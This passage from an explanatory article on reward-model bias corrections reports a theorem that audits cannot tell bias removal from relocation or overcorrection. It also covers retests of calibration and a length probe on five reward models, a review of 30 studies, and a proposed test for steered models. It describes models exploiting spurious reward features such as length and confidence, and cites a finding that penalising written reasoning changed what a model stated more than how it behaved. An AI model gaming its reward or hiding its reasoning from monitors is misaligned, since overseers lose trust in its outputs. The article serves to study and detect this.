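
| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
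| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit result is identical in all four cases because the audit texts and their scores are the same. Adding more texts, or a new category for sycophancy, wouldn't help, because the audit would still lack information about the generator. A partial exception is when the audit texts come from the reference model. A developer can then weight each text by exp(corrected score/β) to estimate what the steered model would write, but this estimate becomes unreliable when steering favors texts that the reference model rarely produces.

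The theorem shows that these cases can occur, but it doesn't show how often audits mislead or rule out that they are useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models whose training labels had different amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. An audit therefore predicts the result to some extent, but it can't guarantee that a particular correction will work.

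According to a companion theorem, one can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring quality and the other features in the steered models' texts. This is nearly true by definition, since the researchers define the outcomes by changes in quality and those features.

Ranking accuracy also does not reflect changes in scale. If a correction halves the spread of the scores without changing their order, accuracy stays the same, but steering at the same β becomes half as strong. Side effects might then shrink only because the steering is weaker.

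### Retests of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration and the length probe on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model chose the best one before and after correction. In the table, a length-adjusted win rate above 50% means a judge preferred the answers chosen after correction. The last three columns show how often the chosen solution to a school math problem was correct.

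| Reward model | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe | Math, uncorrected | Math, calibration | Math, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

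Calibration worked very well by its intended measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length across all answers to general prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On the math problems, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

For example, suppose some prompts call for 50 tokens and others for 450. Prompts that call for longer answers tend to get higher scores, by 0.5 points per 100 tokens, but length doesn't affect the scores of answers to the same prompt. The fitted curve would still rise by 0.5 points per 100 tokens, so subtracting it would penalize longer answers to every prompt, even though there was no length bias to remove. On math problems the curve may slope the other way, because harder problems probably lead to longer solutions and lower scores. Subtracting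 it would then favor longer solutions, which is what the researchers observed.

The probe did better on average, but its win rate with AllenAI-Llama-8B was the worst in the table. Two of the probe's developers, Lamparth and Daniel Fein, also led the retest, so the comparison was not neutral. They left γ at 1 for every reward model, although the calibration method lets users adjust it. Most of the differences are small, and the retest used best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning.

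The researchers did not measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers, so they can't tell whether the three win rates below 50% reflect an overcorrection or a bias that shifted to another trait.

### What 30 published works measured

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 works on reducing bias in reward models or in preference training. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without increasing another:

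- Five showed lower quality in at least one setting. For two of them, calibration and the probe, that evidence comes from the retest.
- Twelve reported better generated text but did not measure a stated set of other biases.
- Thirteen did not measure the correction's effect on the quality of generated text, or did not separate it from other changes.

Crome's developers, unlike most in the group of twelve, measured both length and refusals in generated text. Refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with Crome than with the ordinary reward model. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the steered model's answers, although confidence is the feature that changed in the length experiment.

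The review doesn't show that these methods failed, since a team that measured only win rates may well have removed a bias without introducing another. The standard is also hard to meet, because a team must list in advance which features count as spurious.

### Testing the steered model's own answers

The recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues can be turned into a test:

1. Choose at least two reference models from different families. Steer each one with the original score and again with the corrected score, using several random seeds.
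2. Record the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction. If it has changed, rescale the corrected scores or adjust β so that the steering strength is comparable.
3. Have all the steered models answer new prompts. Measure length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness, along with other likely side effects such as refusals and heavy formatting.
4. Compare the models steered by the corrected score with those steered by the original score. Comparing them only with the reference model would mix the effects of the correction with those of steering in general.
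5. If correctness falls, repeat the test with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If one of these does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removes something useful.

With four seeds, two reference models and two scores, the first step takes 16 training runs. Best-of-N needs much less compute, because both scores can be used to select from the same stored answers, but it steers less strongly and may miss side effects that appear only in reinforcement learning.

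Correctness should be measured independently of the reward. Questions with known answers are best, but one set isn't enough, since the length experiment caused a loss that showed up on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. For open-ended answers, a judge that shares the reward model's preferences would give high scores to the same mistakes. Length-controlled win rates also still depend somewhat on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

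A model's stated confidence is only what it writes about itself, so the test should compare that confidence with the model's accuracy. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty reaching a model's written reasoning changed what the model mentioned more than how it behaved.

A good result on this test means that none of the measured features got worse for those reference models and prompts. An unmeasured feature could still have changed, as ChatGPT's use of "goblin" did before anyone counted it. Lamparth and colleagues state this limit and also note that their method compares averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change. For example, a model could become overconfident about medicine and too hesitant about history, with no change in its average confidence. Reporting the results by topic would reveal that problem.

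The researchers also treat each feature as either spurious or relevant, though length can be both. A longer answer may contain a needed explanation or only padding, and counting tokens doesn't show which one the correction removed.
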